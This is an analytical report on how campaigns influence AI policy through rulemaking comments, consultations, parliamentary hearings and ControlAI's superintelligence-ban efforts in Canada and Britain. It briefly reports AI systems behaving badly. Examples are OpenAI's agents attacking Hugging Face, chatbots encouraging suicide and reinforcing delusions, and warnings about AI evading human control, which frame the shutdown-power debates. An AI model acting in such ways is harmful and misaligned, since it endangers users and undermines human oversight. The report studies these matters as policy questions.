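Longer comments cite more sources, so the researchers adjusted for length when comparing groups of commenters. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. The table shows the other groups' citations as multiples of the business figure.

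| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | 1.2* |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 2.8* |
| Trade associations | 1.7 | 1.1* | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

*The difference from businesses could be due to chance.

According to the paper's summary, universities, governments and civil society cited more research and legal sources than businesses did. That is right for research, but only civil society groups and trade associations clearly cited more legal sources. Trade associations often represent the same companies that cite few sources themselves, so a firm may be leaving the legal argument to its association. Company comments alone would therefore understate the legal sources that industry supplies.

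Some scholars worry about "information capture", in which companies gain control of regulation by overwhelming officials with technical material that nobody else can match. Tran and colleagues found little support for this in the comments alone. But citations are a rough measure of information, because a company may cite nothing and still give a regulator information it could not get elsewhere, such as a description of the company's own safety tests.

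The researchers also call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they broaden the options regulators consider, and businesses "issue advocates", meaning that they narrow them. But the researchers did not record which options any comment supported, so a group that cited thirty papers, all on one side of a question, would look like an honest broker by their measure.

More than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once. Thirty-eight commenters (13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations) made 55 per cent of these self-citations. About 42 per cent of the research articles cited were preprints, which other scientists had not yet formally reviewed, and this share did not reliably differ between groups.

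The study describes the comments regulators received but doesn't measure what regulators did with them, so it can't show that a well-referenced comment has more influence than an unsupported one.

### Whether comments change rules

Studies on other subjects have compared comments with final rules, and their results conflict. Early studies found little sign that businesses had more influence than others. In 2006, Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not, according to *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026). Businesses may also have an advantage after the comment period, when the White House reviews significant rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 rules at that stage and found that they were more likely to change when only business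 groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

Alexander Love (2026) analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 to study what it means when an agency cites a comment. About two-thirds of the citations came with no change to the binding text, as Tran and colleagues report. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to protect their rules in court while keeping their own policy. The duty to respond to significant comments encourages this. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, in the Yale Law Journal, courts long treated that duty as part of judging whether a rule was arbitrary, until the Supreme Court described it about a decade ago as a separate procedural requirement.

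An AI campaign named in a final rule knows that the agency took its comment seriously enough to answer. A third of citations came with a change, but the agency might have made some of those changes anyway.

In *DOCKET*, a much larger study with more encouraging results, Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them to agencies' responses and to individual provisions. Agencies agreed with 25 per cent of the comments they responded to, partly agreed with 11 per cent and disagreed with 35 per cent. When agencies modified a provision, they copied wording directly from 11 per cent of the comments matched to it and paraphrased another 12 per cent. For newly added provisions, the figures were 26 and 32 per cent.

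These figures don't contradict Love's, because they cover only comments on provisions that the agency modified or added. In the dockets where the researchers could compare a proposal with its final rule, agencies modified 12,466 provisions and left 80,246 unchanged. The percentages exclude commenters who asked for changes to those 80,246. Shared wording is also weaker evidence of influence than it seems, since an agency may already have been planning the change. Human reviewers checked 51 cases that the model had labelled as directly adopted wording and agreed with the label in 80 per cent of them.

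Fan and Yao examined individual obligations, such as deadlines and reporting duties, in 36 rulemakings by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA staff revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, and 51.5 per cent of the others. The gap could reflect influence, or it could arise because people comment most on rules that an agency is going to rework heavily. Among obligations within the same rule, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. Most revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether staff revised it.

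What a comment asks for probably matters more than how many people agree with it. On rules with large economic effects, agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised, according to *When Will They Listen?*, published by the Mercatus Center. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Agencies replied in most detail to arguments that a rule lacked a legal basis, but rarely changed policy in response. This suggests that a campaign asking an agency to define an AI "incident" more precisely is more likely to succeed than one asking it to license developers.

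Comments may also be better at getting provisions removed from a proposed rule than at getting them added. A study of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, found that individual investors' views matched the outcome about 7 percentage points more often where the SEC dropped something it had proposed. The researchers suggest in *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog) that dropping a provision is often easier and legally safer than rewriting it.

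None of these methods works if the agency doesn't invite public comments. In the first six months of the second Trump administration, six science agencies issued roughly 600 final rules and skipped public comment on 182 of them, according to *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025), published by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

### Mass comment campaigns

*Lost in the Flood?*, by Balla, Beck and colleagues, is the best-known study of mass comment campaigns, and it found that they had little success. It examined 1,049 campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA mentioned the campaigns in its responses, but less often than other comments. Its final rules were generally not consistent with the changes that commenters had asked for, especially those requested by mass campaigns. The paper's explanation is that the law requires agencies to consider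 relevant material, and form letters contain little of it.

As with lobbying records, the comparison could understate influence if groups mobilise mainly when an agency already opposes them. Balla and colleagues add that campaigns may not mainly aim to change the rule, since they can also bring an organisation members and donations.

According to research described in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025), individuals tend to send mass comments with little new information, while well-resourced groups send very long ones that appear to aim at "packing the record" for later lawsuits. If a group expects to challenge a rule in court, its comment can be useful even if the agency rejects all of it.

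Public pressure could still reach an agency through the elected officials who oversee it, a route that the thesis chapter *Policy Influence* investigates. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC between 2010 and 2022. It found that the SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs and majority-party members than to other members, but was more responsive to higher-quality comments. Persuading a powerful representative to sign a form letter may therefore add little, at least at the SEC, which is more independent of politicians than most agencies.

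### Consultations in the United States, Australia and Colombia

Governments hold many AI consultations while still deciding on their approach, before any rule exists. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compared three of these on who took part, how governments advertised them and whether officials showed what they had done with the answers.

| | United States | Australia | Colombia |
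|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI models whose weights anyone can download | Safe and responsible AI | A national AI roadmap |
| Comment period | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 |
| Responses | 326 | 510 | 73 |
| Largest group | Individuals (74%) | Individuals (36% of published responses) | Academics (57.5%) |

In its consultation on AI, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked 9 main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most commenters answered only a few. It advertised the consultation through an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. In its report, published that July, the agency mentioned that it had sought comments but did not show how they had affected its conclusions.

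Colombia's science ministry released its draft roadmap two days before comments opened and did not attach it to the announcement. It published the final version six days after comments closed and wrote that the public's input had improved the roadmap. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version had the same structure and content as the draft, with no changes marked as coming from the consultation. When they asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant contributions, which outsiders cannot verify.

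In Australia, officials supplemented the written consultation with a virtual town hall for 345 participants and 11 smaller roundtables. Five months after comments closed, the government published an interim response that linked concerns people had raised to measures it planned, such as a temporary expert group to design safeguards for AI. It also responded to particular submissions, including one from an anonymous individual.

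Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was "responsive", because none changed policy in response to the comments. That seems harsh on Australia, where officials linked the expert group to what people had asked for. They also object that fewer than 1 per cent of each population took part, but that standard is unrealistic, since hardly any written consultation on a technical subject would meet it. The stronger criticism is that two of the governments did not show whether or how comments affected their decisions. Without that information, campaigners can't tell whether officials rejected their argument or never read it, so they can't learn how to write a better comment.

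### The British consultation on copyright and AI

In late 2024 the British government consulted the public on how copyright law should apply when companies copy books, music and images to train AI. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* lists the four options. Option 0 was to leave the law as it was. Option 1 was to strengthen copyright by requiring a licence in all cases. Option 2 was to let developers copy works freely through a broad exception for data mining. Option 3, which the government said it preferred, was to let developers train on copyright works unless the owner opted out.

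The consultation had received over 11,500 responses when it closed in February 2025. About 10,000 came through the government's online portal. Of these, 88 per cent supported option 1, 7 per cent option 0 and 3 per cent the government's preferred option, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). These percentages exclude the roughly 1,500 responses that arrived by other routes.

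Many responses repeated or built on template letters from interested organisations, so the 88 per cent does not measure British opinion. The government pointed out that the split partly reflected how many creators had replied, and technology companies favoured options 3 and 2, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Government publishes progress report on copyright and AI*. Officials read every response individually, according to the UK government report.

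On 18 March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. It did not adopt option 1 either. Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) explains that companies still need a licence to copy protected works in Britain for commercial AI training. In practice, the outcome was therefore closest to option 0, which 7 per cent had chosen. Simmons & Simmons understood the government to have ruled out option 2, while another law firm, Osborne Clarke, wrote that all the options were still open.

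The creative industries stopped the change they feared but did not get the stronger law they had asked for. Blocking a proposal was easier than getting a new one adopted, as was also the case with a safety bill.

It is hard to say how much the consultation contributed, because ministers were under pressure from several directions. During 2025 the House of Lords and the House of Commons fought over copyright in a data bill. The compromise that ended the dispute required the government to publish a report on AI and copyright, with an economic assessment of all four options, by 18 March 2026 (Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal on copyright*). According to the lawyers Berry and Huang, this duty is in sections 135 and 136 of the resulting Data (Use and Access) Act. Before the government's report came out, ministers had also admitted that naming a preference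 had been a mistake. Shortly before its publication, a House of Lords committee issued its own report on the subject (SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*, 2026).

When the government published the breakdown of responses in December 2025, the heads of the Writers' Guild and the performers' union Equity both cited it in demanding that ministers change course (Broadcast's *Almost nine in 10 respondents advocate for rights protections on tech*). The government's own plan was backed by 3 per cent of responses, which is embarrassing whoever sent them in. The template letters may have helped people who were already lobbying, even if no official found a new argument in them. But Parliament had set the deadline before anyone saw the figures, and the government might have retreated without them.

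British ministers could drop their plan because of political embarrassment, but a US agency would have to justify dropping a plan with the evidence on record. The case is therefore better evidence about consultations run by politicians than about US rulemaking.

### Comments written or delivered by AI

AI-written letters to legislators are already hard to tell from human ones, but AI-written consultation comments often make different arguments from the public's. Spangher and colleagues asked five language models to comment on 558 proposed rules and compared the results with real comments. The models imitated the style of human comments much better than their arguments, and people had made only 18 to 30 per cent of the models' points. Only 5 per cent of the points from one model, GPT-5 mini, opposed a proposal outright, compared with 30 per cent of human points. Most models' comments agreed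 most with those from government bodies and least with those from labour unions, and instructing a model to write as a union did not fix this.

The models were all at least a year old when the study came out, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a supporter who lets a chatbot draft a comment with little guidance may send an agency a milder view than their own.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes having an AI agent interview a person about a policy question and then represent that person in a text discussion with other people's agents. Each agent sends one message per round, and a separate, neutral agent drafts a policy and revises it as the arguments come in. People could then contribute to many more decisions than they have time for, including technical ones.

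The researchers first had agents representing invented people hold 1,000 discussions about how to govern large groups of cooperating AI agents. The agents agreed almost at once, and the invented people were easily satisfied with whatever text resulted. To create disagreement, the researchers then asked agents to divide a budget between four AI safety priorities. They measured a person's influence by how closely the final budget matched the one that person had wanted. For example, if someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settled on 25 per cent each, the two budgets would overlap by 80 per cent.

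In 5,947 of these discussions, a person's agent had more influence if it wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later in the round. Agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those built on any of four rival models. In a real consultation, people who knew these tactics or could pay for a better model would get more of what they wanted.

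The researchers then tested the system on 746 Americans, chosen to match the population by age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person tried three processes in random order and rated them out of 10. The average rating was 7.6 for joining a discussion with four AI agents, 6.9 for sending an agent to the discussion, and 6.1 for giving views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. People rated the first two about equally fair.

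According to the paper, agents closed 68 per cent of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and taking part directly. That figure comes from one of three satisfaction measures. The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the direct comparison of the three processes and 40 per cent for the ratings people gave during the discussions.

Each discussion included at most one real person, and AI played everyone else. The experiment therefore shows how people felt about being represented, but not whether agents for hundreds of real people who disagree would reach a fair result. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which they had not tried. Four in five were moderately or extremely worried about people manipulating the system. One wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled".

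The system also doesn't solve the problem that Love and Balla describe, since an agency could ignore a policy drafted by agents as easily as it could ignore form letters. It might make comments harder to sort, because agents would word each one differently. At least seven federal agencies already use AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues, so software could end up both writing the comments and deciding which ones officials read. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak, to stop the most talkative from dominating, but they have not tested this.

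## Committee hearings on AI

Most contact between campaigns and lawmakers happens in private, and the campaign's own account is often the only record. Committee hearings are usually public and transcribed, so a campaign can quote a legislator's or minister's words years later.

Campaigners get less time at hearings than in briefings. When Andrea Miotti of ControlAI testified to the Canadian House of Commons' ethics committee in January 2026, he had five minutes for his opening statement and shared the question period with two other witnesses. ControlAI's only staff member in Canada spends at least half an hour with each lawmaker he briefs. But the hearing put ControlAI's requests on the official record and let Miotti present them to MPs from several parties at once.

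A hearing is also easier to get than a law, because a committee chair can call one without a veto-proof majority in Congress. Wiblin notes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the US House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, too few to override a presidential veto.

### How committees choose witnesses

In Congress, the majority party's committee staff choose most witnesses, and the minority usually invites at least one. In Canadian House of Commons committees, the parties propose witnesses and the committee divides the places among the parties. A campaign that wants to testify therefore has to persuade a member or an aide to propose it as a witness.

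For *How Are Politicians Informed?*, Ban, Park and You (2023) compiled records of 74,082 congressional hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They found that some kinds of witnesses provide more analytical information than others, and that partisan considerations affect how much committees turn to outsiders and whom they ask. An invitation to testify may therefore mean that the chair already agreed with the campaign.

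A one-sided witness list can influence a committee's conclusions. In April 2026 the Canadian House heritage committee recommended that developers obtain creators' permission before training AI on their work. It had heard 43 witnesses over seven meetings, most of them from copyright organisations, cultural industry associations and cultural policy groups. Michael Geist, a University of Ottawa law professor who had testified and warned against new barriers to using Canadian works, writes in *AI Without Canada* (Geist, 2026) that "the witness list tells much of the story." But the committee was studying AI's effects on the creative industries, so it was likely to call people from them, and MPs who already sympathised with creators may have proposed those witnesses.

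Committees can be open to witnesses who disagree with most others. In May 2026 Geist made his fourth appearance on AI in a few months, this time before a Senate committee. When a senator asked the previous panel who supported banning children from social media and AI chatbots, nearly everyone raised a hand. Geist opposed the ban and found the senators open to debate, according to his *Why Social Media and AI Chatbot Bans for Kids Are Bad Policy* (2026).

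### What a hearing can produce

At hearings, ministers sometimes make commitments that outsiders can check. On 2 February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, told the House science committee that he would publish a new national AI strategy in the first quarter of the year, according to Global News' *AI strategy must prioritize trust as Canadians voice skepticism* (2026). The strategy came out in June, after that deadline.

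Committee hearings usually lead to a report, and these reports vary widely. In April 2026 the whole Canadian Senate sat as a committee to question Solomon about AI, and its report is a single sentence recording that it heard from him. In Britain, Parliament's joint human rights committee questioned academics including Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, and then published 20 recommendations in the autumn of 2026. They include due diligence duties for AI developers and a ban on software that infers people's emotions, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026). Ministers had the usual two months to reply.

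A second report from Canada's heritage committee, this one on social media, called for an independent regulator that would also cover AI chatbots. Western Standard's *MPs call for ban on targeted social media advertising* notes that the recommendations resemble the government's Bill C-34. The committee could have influenced the bill, followed it, or heard the same arguments as ministers.

### The "Oversight of AI" hearings in the US Senate

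Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. They covered rules for AI, principles for regulation, legislation, journalism, election deepfakes and the views of industry insiders. Leach sorted the witnesses by sector, then worked alone through 15 hours of testimony to find the ideas about AI that participants shared, marking passages of one to six lines and grouping them into themes.

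According to the paper, the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", which supplied ten of the sixteen. But the paper's appendix lists 21 witnesses, and their labels show a less lopsided mix.

| Leach's label | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry and academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| News and media organisations | 3 |
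| Academia only | 3 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |
| State government | 1 |

The industry's share of witnesses is 38 per cent on the narrowest count and 62 per cent on the widest. No witness represented a trade union or a consumer group. The labels are also a poor guide to what the witnesses wanted. For example, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI whom Leach places partly in the industry, had signed a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful systems.

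Leach found three shared ideas, the first being that AI will bring tremendous benefits. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said AI might one day help to cure cancer but could not do so yet. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses", without Altman's caveat.

The second idea was that nobody can stop AI. William Dally of the chipmaker NVIDIA said the genie was out of the bottle, and Senator Cory Booker said nobody could put it back. Blumenthal, noting that some experts wanted a pause, said, "I don't think it's going to happen". The third idea was that American AI protects American values. One chief executive warned against copying China's approach to regulation, and Senator Chris Coons wanted AI that would strengthen open markets and democracy.

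Leach argues that senators took up these ideas from the industry, but in some of the examples the senator spoke first. Booker made his remark about the genie at the first hearing, and Dally made his at the third. Coons spoke at the first hearing, and the warning about China came at the fifth. The quotations show that senators and executives talked about AI in similar ways, which they might have done without any hearings.

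The study is also limited because it relies on one reader's judgement. Leach chose "representative examples" and did not count how often each idea came up or was challenged. The analysis started from theories about hidden power and industry influence, so a reader who started from different theories might have found other themes in the same transcripts, such as fear of catastrophe. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was causing "significant harm to the world".

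Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had both signed the pause letter, testified at the hearing where Blumenthal, the chair, said a pause would not happen. Having sympathetic experts as witnesses did not make their most ambitious request seem realistic to him.

Industry witnesses can repeat a message over many years, on a scale few volunteer campaigns could match. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that technology executives had presented privacy as a matter of individual control at more than 15 hearings of one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020.

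### The Canadian hearings on superintelligence

ControlAI's work in Canada depends mainly on one person, Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher formerly in Bengio's group in Montreal. He first met with a lawmaker in July 2025. ControlAI reports that it briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months, and that Buteau briefed 34 in February 2026. By late November he had given over 200 briefings to more than 135 lawmakers, nearly a third of Parliament, according to his retrospective, *You (yes You) might secretly be really good at xrisk advocacy!* (2026).

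ControlAI also stated, in a March 2026 account of its results, that its work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in the Canadian Parliament, but the parliamentary record supports a weaker claim.

The House ethics committee held most of the hearings that can be matched to ControlAI's account. It adopted the motion for its AI study on 17 September 2025, about two months after Buteau's first meeting. The motion called for a study of AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated", and did not mention superintelligence (House of Commons of Canada, *Evidence*, 2025, the official transcript). The House industry committee adopted a motion for its own AI study five days later.

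MPs had also heard about extreme risks before ControlAI arrived. While an earlier Parliament was considering Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, the safety consultant Jérémie Harris told the industry committee that the law should ban systems that introduce "extreme risks", according to ITBusiness.ca's *AI systems with WMD power will be here soon*. The bill never passed. The group AI Governance and Safety Canada had been making recommendations to the federal government since 2022.

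ControlAI could more plausibly have influenced who testified. The table lists five sittings in the two chambers and the witnesses most relevant to ControlAI's claim.

| Date | Committee | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2025 | House ethics | Connor Leahy and a colleague from the AI company Conjecture; a lawyer, Piovesan |
| 26 January 2026 | House ethics | Miotti; Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada; Steven Adler, formerly of OpenAI; Etienne Brisson of the Human Line Project |
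| 2 February 2026 | House ethics | The AI researcher David Krueger; Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute; the privacy commissioner |
| 5 February 2026 | House ethics | Solomon, the AI minister |
| 15 April 2026 | Senate transport and communications | Leahy, by then ControlAI's US director, and others |

In its account, ControlAI names five of the 11 witnesses from the first three sittings: Leahy, Miotti, Krueger, Aguirre and Tegmark. Buteau had been meeting MPs for about five months by December, so he may well have suggested some of these witnesses, but the transcripts do not record who proposed them. At most, the record supports the claim that ControlAI helped bring superintelligence into a study that MPs had already decided to hold.

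Miotti told the committee that Canada should publicly recognise superintelligence as a security threat, form a coalition of countries to work towards an international ban, and prohibit its development on Canadian soil. He argued that smaller powers can start such processes. He cited the first Pugwash conference on nuclear disarmament, held in Nova Scotia in 1957 with funding from a Canadian industrialist, and human reproductive cloning, where many other countries followed after Britain and Japan moved to ban it.

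The Liberal MP Abdelhaq Sari objected that nuclear weapons and cloning are tied to a territory, while a Canadian can use software made anywhere. He thought governments could teach people to use AI well but could not slow its creation. His objection is strongest against Miotti's third request, because few of the companies building the most capable models are Canadian, and weaker against an international ban, which would apply where the developers are.

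Other MPs kept raising harms that had already happened. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, accepted that superintelligence could be a crisis for humanity but asked first about chatbots that had encouraged suicide and about fake sexual images. "We might first have to address these very real and serious challenges," he told Tessari L'Allié earlier that afternoon, according to the House of Commons of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). Adler replied that both kinds of harm came from companies competing too fast to be careful. He had run a test, which cost less than a dollar, that would have shown OpenAI that ChatGPT was reinforcing users' delusions.

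Luc Thériault of the Bloc Québécois came closest to ControlAI's position. He asked whether defending against ever more powerful systems was a losing strategy, and whether governments would eventually have to stop their development. The Bloc's MPs later backed ControlAI's statement as a group. His questions are at most weak evidence that the hearing had an effect, because Buteau was also briefing MPs privately throughout.

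The ethics committee's hearings have produced little. In April its chair, John Brassard, blamed competing priorities and parliamentary gamesmanship for keeping the committee from its work on AI, according to The Wire Report's *AI, access to information studies delayed by other priorities at ETHI committee* (2026). The committee does not appear to have published a report on AI since.

The Senate of Canada's human rights committee, which also heard from ControlAI, did publish a report, *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Its executive summary concentrates on jobs, inequality, workplace surveillance and accountability. ControlAI's testimony was one of many contributions to the study, which had a much broader subject.

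### What the Canadian government did next

In June 2026, ControlAI launched its Canadian statement calling for an international ban on superintelligence, with the support of more than 30 MPs and senators, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*. One MP signed on behalf of the Bloc's members, so the total probably includes people who did not sign individually. By late November, over 40 parliamentarians had backed the statement.

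The government published its national AI strategy a few days after the launch, too soon for the signatures to have affected it much. The strategy gave Canada's AI Safety Institute $50 million. In September, Solomon announced that Canada and Germany would invest up to $300 million in LawZero, Bengio's non-profit, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. Prime Minister Mark Carney called for an international "technology stability board", modelled on the body that monitors the global financial system. Solomon would not say directly whether he thought AI posed an existential risk, according to The Canadian Press' *As the debate over AI’s safety rages on around the world* (2026).

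A week later he was discussing the board with other G7 ministers. The board would test models before release, but no government had launched it by then, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. Testing models falls somewhat short of what Miotti asked for. A board could become the basis for a ban, but it could equally approve ever more capable systems.

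The September announcements are also hard to credit to the hearings. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. In September, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and the heads of both companies called for slower development. The European Commission's president, who had not attended the Canadian hearings, was also calling for joint work on testing and early warning. Bengio's own standing may explain the LawZero funding better than the hearings do. Geist (2026), who sat beside him when he appeared before the industry committee in March, writes in *Setting Canada's AI Policy Priorities* that Bengio drew most of the questions.

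### Do hearings replace action?

Critics of hearings can point to a long record of warnings without laws. In August 2023 a British Commons committee urged the government to commit that November to a narrow AI law. The committee warned that Britain otherwise could not pass one until the end of 2025, according to *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. Ministers did not take the advice, and in 2026 another committee was still asking for legislation. Canadian MPs heard about extreme risks in hearings on the failed bill, and new witnesses gave similar warnings in 2025 and 2026. A government can cite ongoing studies as a reason to wait, and a legislator can ask a worried question on camera without supporting any measure.

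The argument for hearings is that legislators need them before they can write a good law. Geist told the industry committee that pressure to "do something" was understandable but risky, and that Canada's failed AI bill had been a rushed response to it. Hearings can also lead to bills. Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act about a year after their last "Oversight of AI" hearing. The bill has not become law, and legislators who chair hearings on AI were probably more likely to write such a bill anyway.

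How much the delay matters depends on how soon the danger arrives. Tessari L'Allié told MPs that many experts thought smarter-than-human AI was possible within two to five years, and acknowledged that legislation might take two, three or five years. If he is right about both, a year-long study uses up much of the time available, even if it eventually produces a law. If the technology is decades away, taking a year to avoid a bad law does little harm.

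Campaigns can reduce the risk of delay by asking for a deadline as well as a hearing. The British human rights committee's report came with a date for the government's response. One Canadian Senate committee must finish its AI study by 31 December 2026, according to the Senate of Canada. The ethics committee's motion set the subject of its study, but other business could still delay it.

Canadian MPs are considering a permanent House committee on AI. Legree (2026) reports in *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* that the idea has support across parties, partly because the existing studies have overwhelmed MPs. At least seven House and Senate committees studied AI in 2025 and 2026. A single committee could keep questioning a minister about a promise until he kept it, which is hard when each study ends with its own report. It would also give one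 chair the power to keep superintelligence off the agenda.

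## The British campaign to ban superintelligence

ControlAI began work in Britain seven months before its first briefing in Canada, and its British campaign has gone further, producing a bill to ban superintelligence. The campaign is unusually well documented, although most of the figures come from ControlAI or its allies.

### From cold contact to the House of Lords

ControlAI started contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024, when it knew none of them. By 5 May 2026, 125 had signed its statement, according to an evaluation by the forum user lgonza and a co-author on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in devolved legislatures such as the Scottish Parliament. About three staff members did the briefing. They held more than 160 meetings, including one with the office of Keir Starmer,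 whom Andy Burnham replaced as prime minister in July 2026.

The evaluators credit ControlAI with spearheading two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. The peer who opened the first, on 8 January, thanked ControlAI for help with the speech, according to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026). The speech cited a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about AI systems that might evade human control. According to Westminster Brief, a site that republishes parliamentary debates, the peer who opened the second, on 29 January, wanted safeguards so that superintelligence would develop only safely, a much weaker demand than a ban.

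PauseAI was also helping. According to Westminster Brief, when Iqbal Mohamed opened the Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025, he thanked two people from PauseAI and urged MPs to read its briefing. He later backed an amendment that ControlAI had worked on, so neither group can claim sole credit for his support.

### An amendment that never came to a vote

On 18 March 2026 Alex Sobel tabled his amendment on emergency shutdown powers, which ControlAI had helped to draft. It would have changed the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as energy and water. Because this was a government bill, it was a more promising route than a private member's bill. According to UK Parliament, eleven MPs added their names: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from the Welsh party Plaid Cymru, and Mohamed.

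Andrea Miotti of ControlAI said the proposed shutdown powers would also help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligence on British soil, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. That is doubtful because, as worded, the powers covered only systems already available to many people or to essential services, so a model still in development would probably have fallen outside them.

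MPs debated the amendment on 16 June alongside more than 20 others, according to Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). They voted on only three. All three lost, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), and the closest vote, on sharing information with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial, was 162 to 246. Sobel's amendment never came to a vote, and the bill left the Commons without it. Since even the closest vote was lost by 84, his amendment would probably have lost too.

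In July Sobel urged the Lords to take up the idea, and in early September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones tabled his own version. The government rejected it on 11 September. A spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026).

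This reply is only partly convincing, because shutdown powers could still stop an attack by a system running in a British data centre. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a different objection, that British firms also need to rely less on foreign technology.

By 30 November the bill had not become law. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises it as covering tougher security rules, larger fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. The summary does not mention a power to shut down AI systems.

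### The ban bill and the letter

Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbench MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The government refused to back it the same day. Three days later ControlAI published the letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. According to Stan, the signatories included 15 former ministers, former civil service head Robin Butler and former Northern Ireland first minister Arlene Foster.

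At least a dozen of the 93 Westminster supporters of ControlAI's statement did not sign the letter, even if everyone who signed the letter had already signed the statement. They may have objected to a ban or missed the email. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the two lists, which would show how many people who wanted regulation did not also call for a ban.

The bill was due for its second reading on Friday 13 November. Bills introduced under the Ten Minute Rule usually wait behind those of MPs who won places in an annual ballot, and many are never debated. It is unclear from news coverage whether MPs reached Sobel's bill that day. Burnham's office did not mention the bill in its announcement on AI 17 days later. Lawyers writing on Mondaq had expected the bill to go little further without government backing. They don't expect the next King's Speech, in which the government announces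 its planned laws, until late 2027 at the earliest.

At the Labour Party conference, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave another reason for refusing. He said Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacks the energy and data centres to build it and because its copyright law makes training a frontier model there illegal. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thought Narayan was overstating the law. Developers can train on material they own or have licensed. If they copy material without permission, its owners may sue them, but they are unlikely to have committed a crime. Copyright law therefore raises the cost of training a model, regardless of its capabilities.

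### Redoing the evaluation's arithmetic

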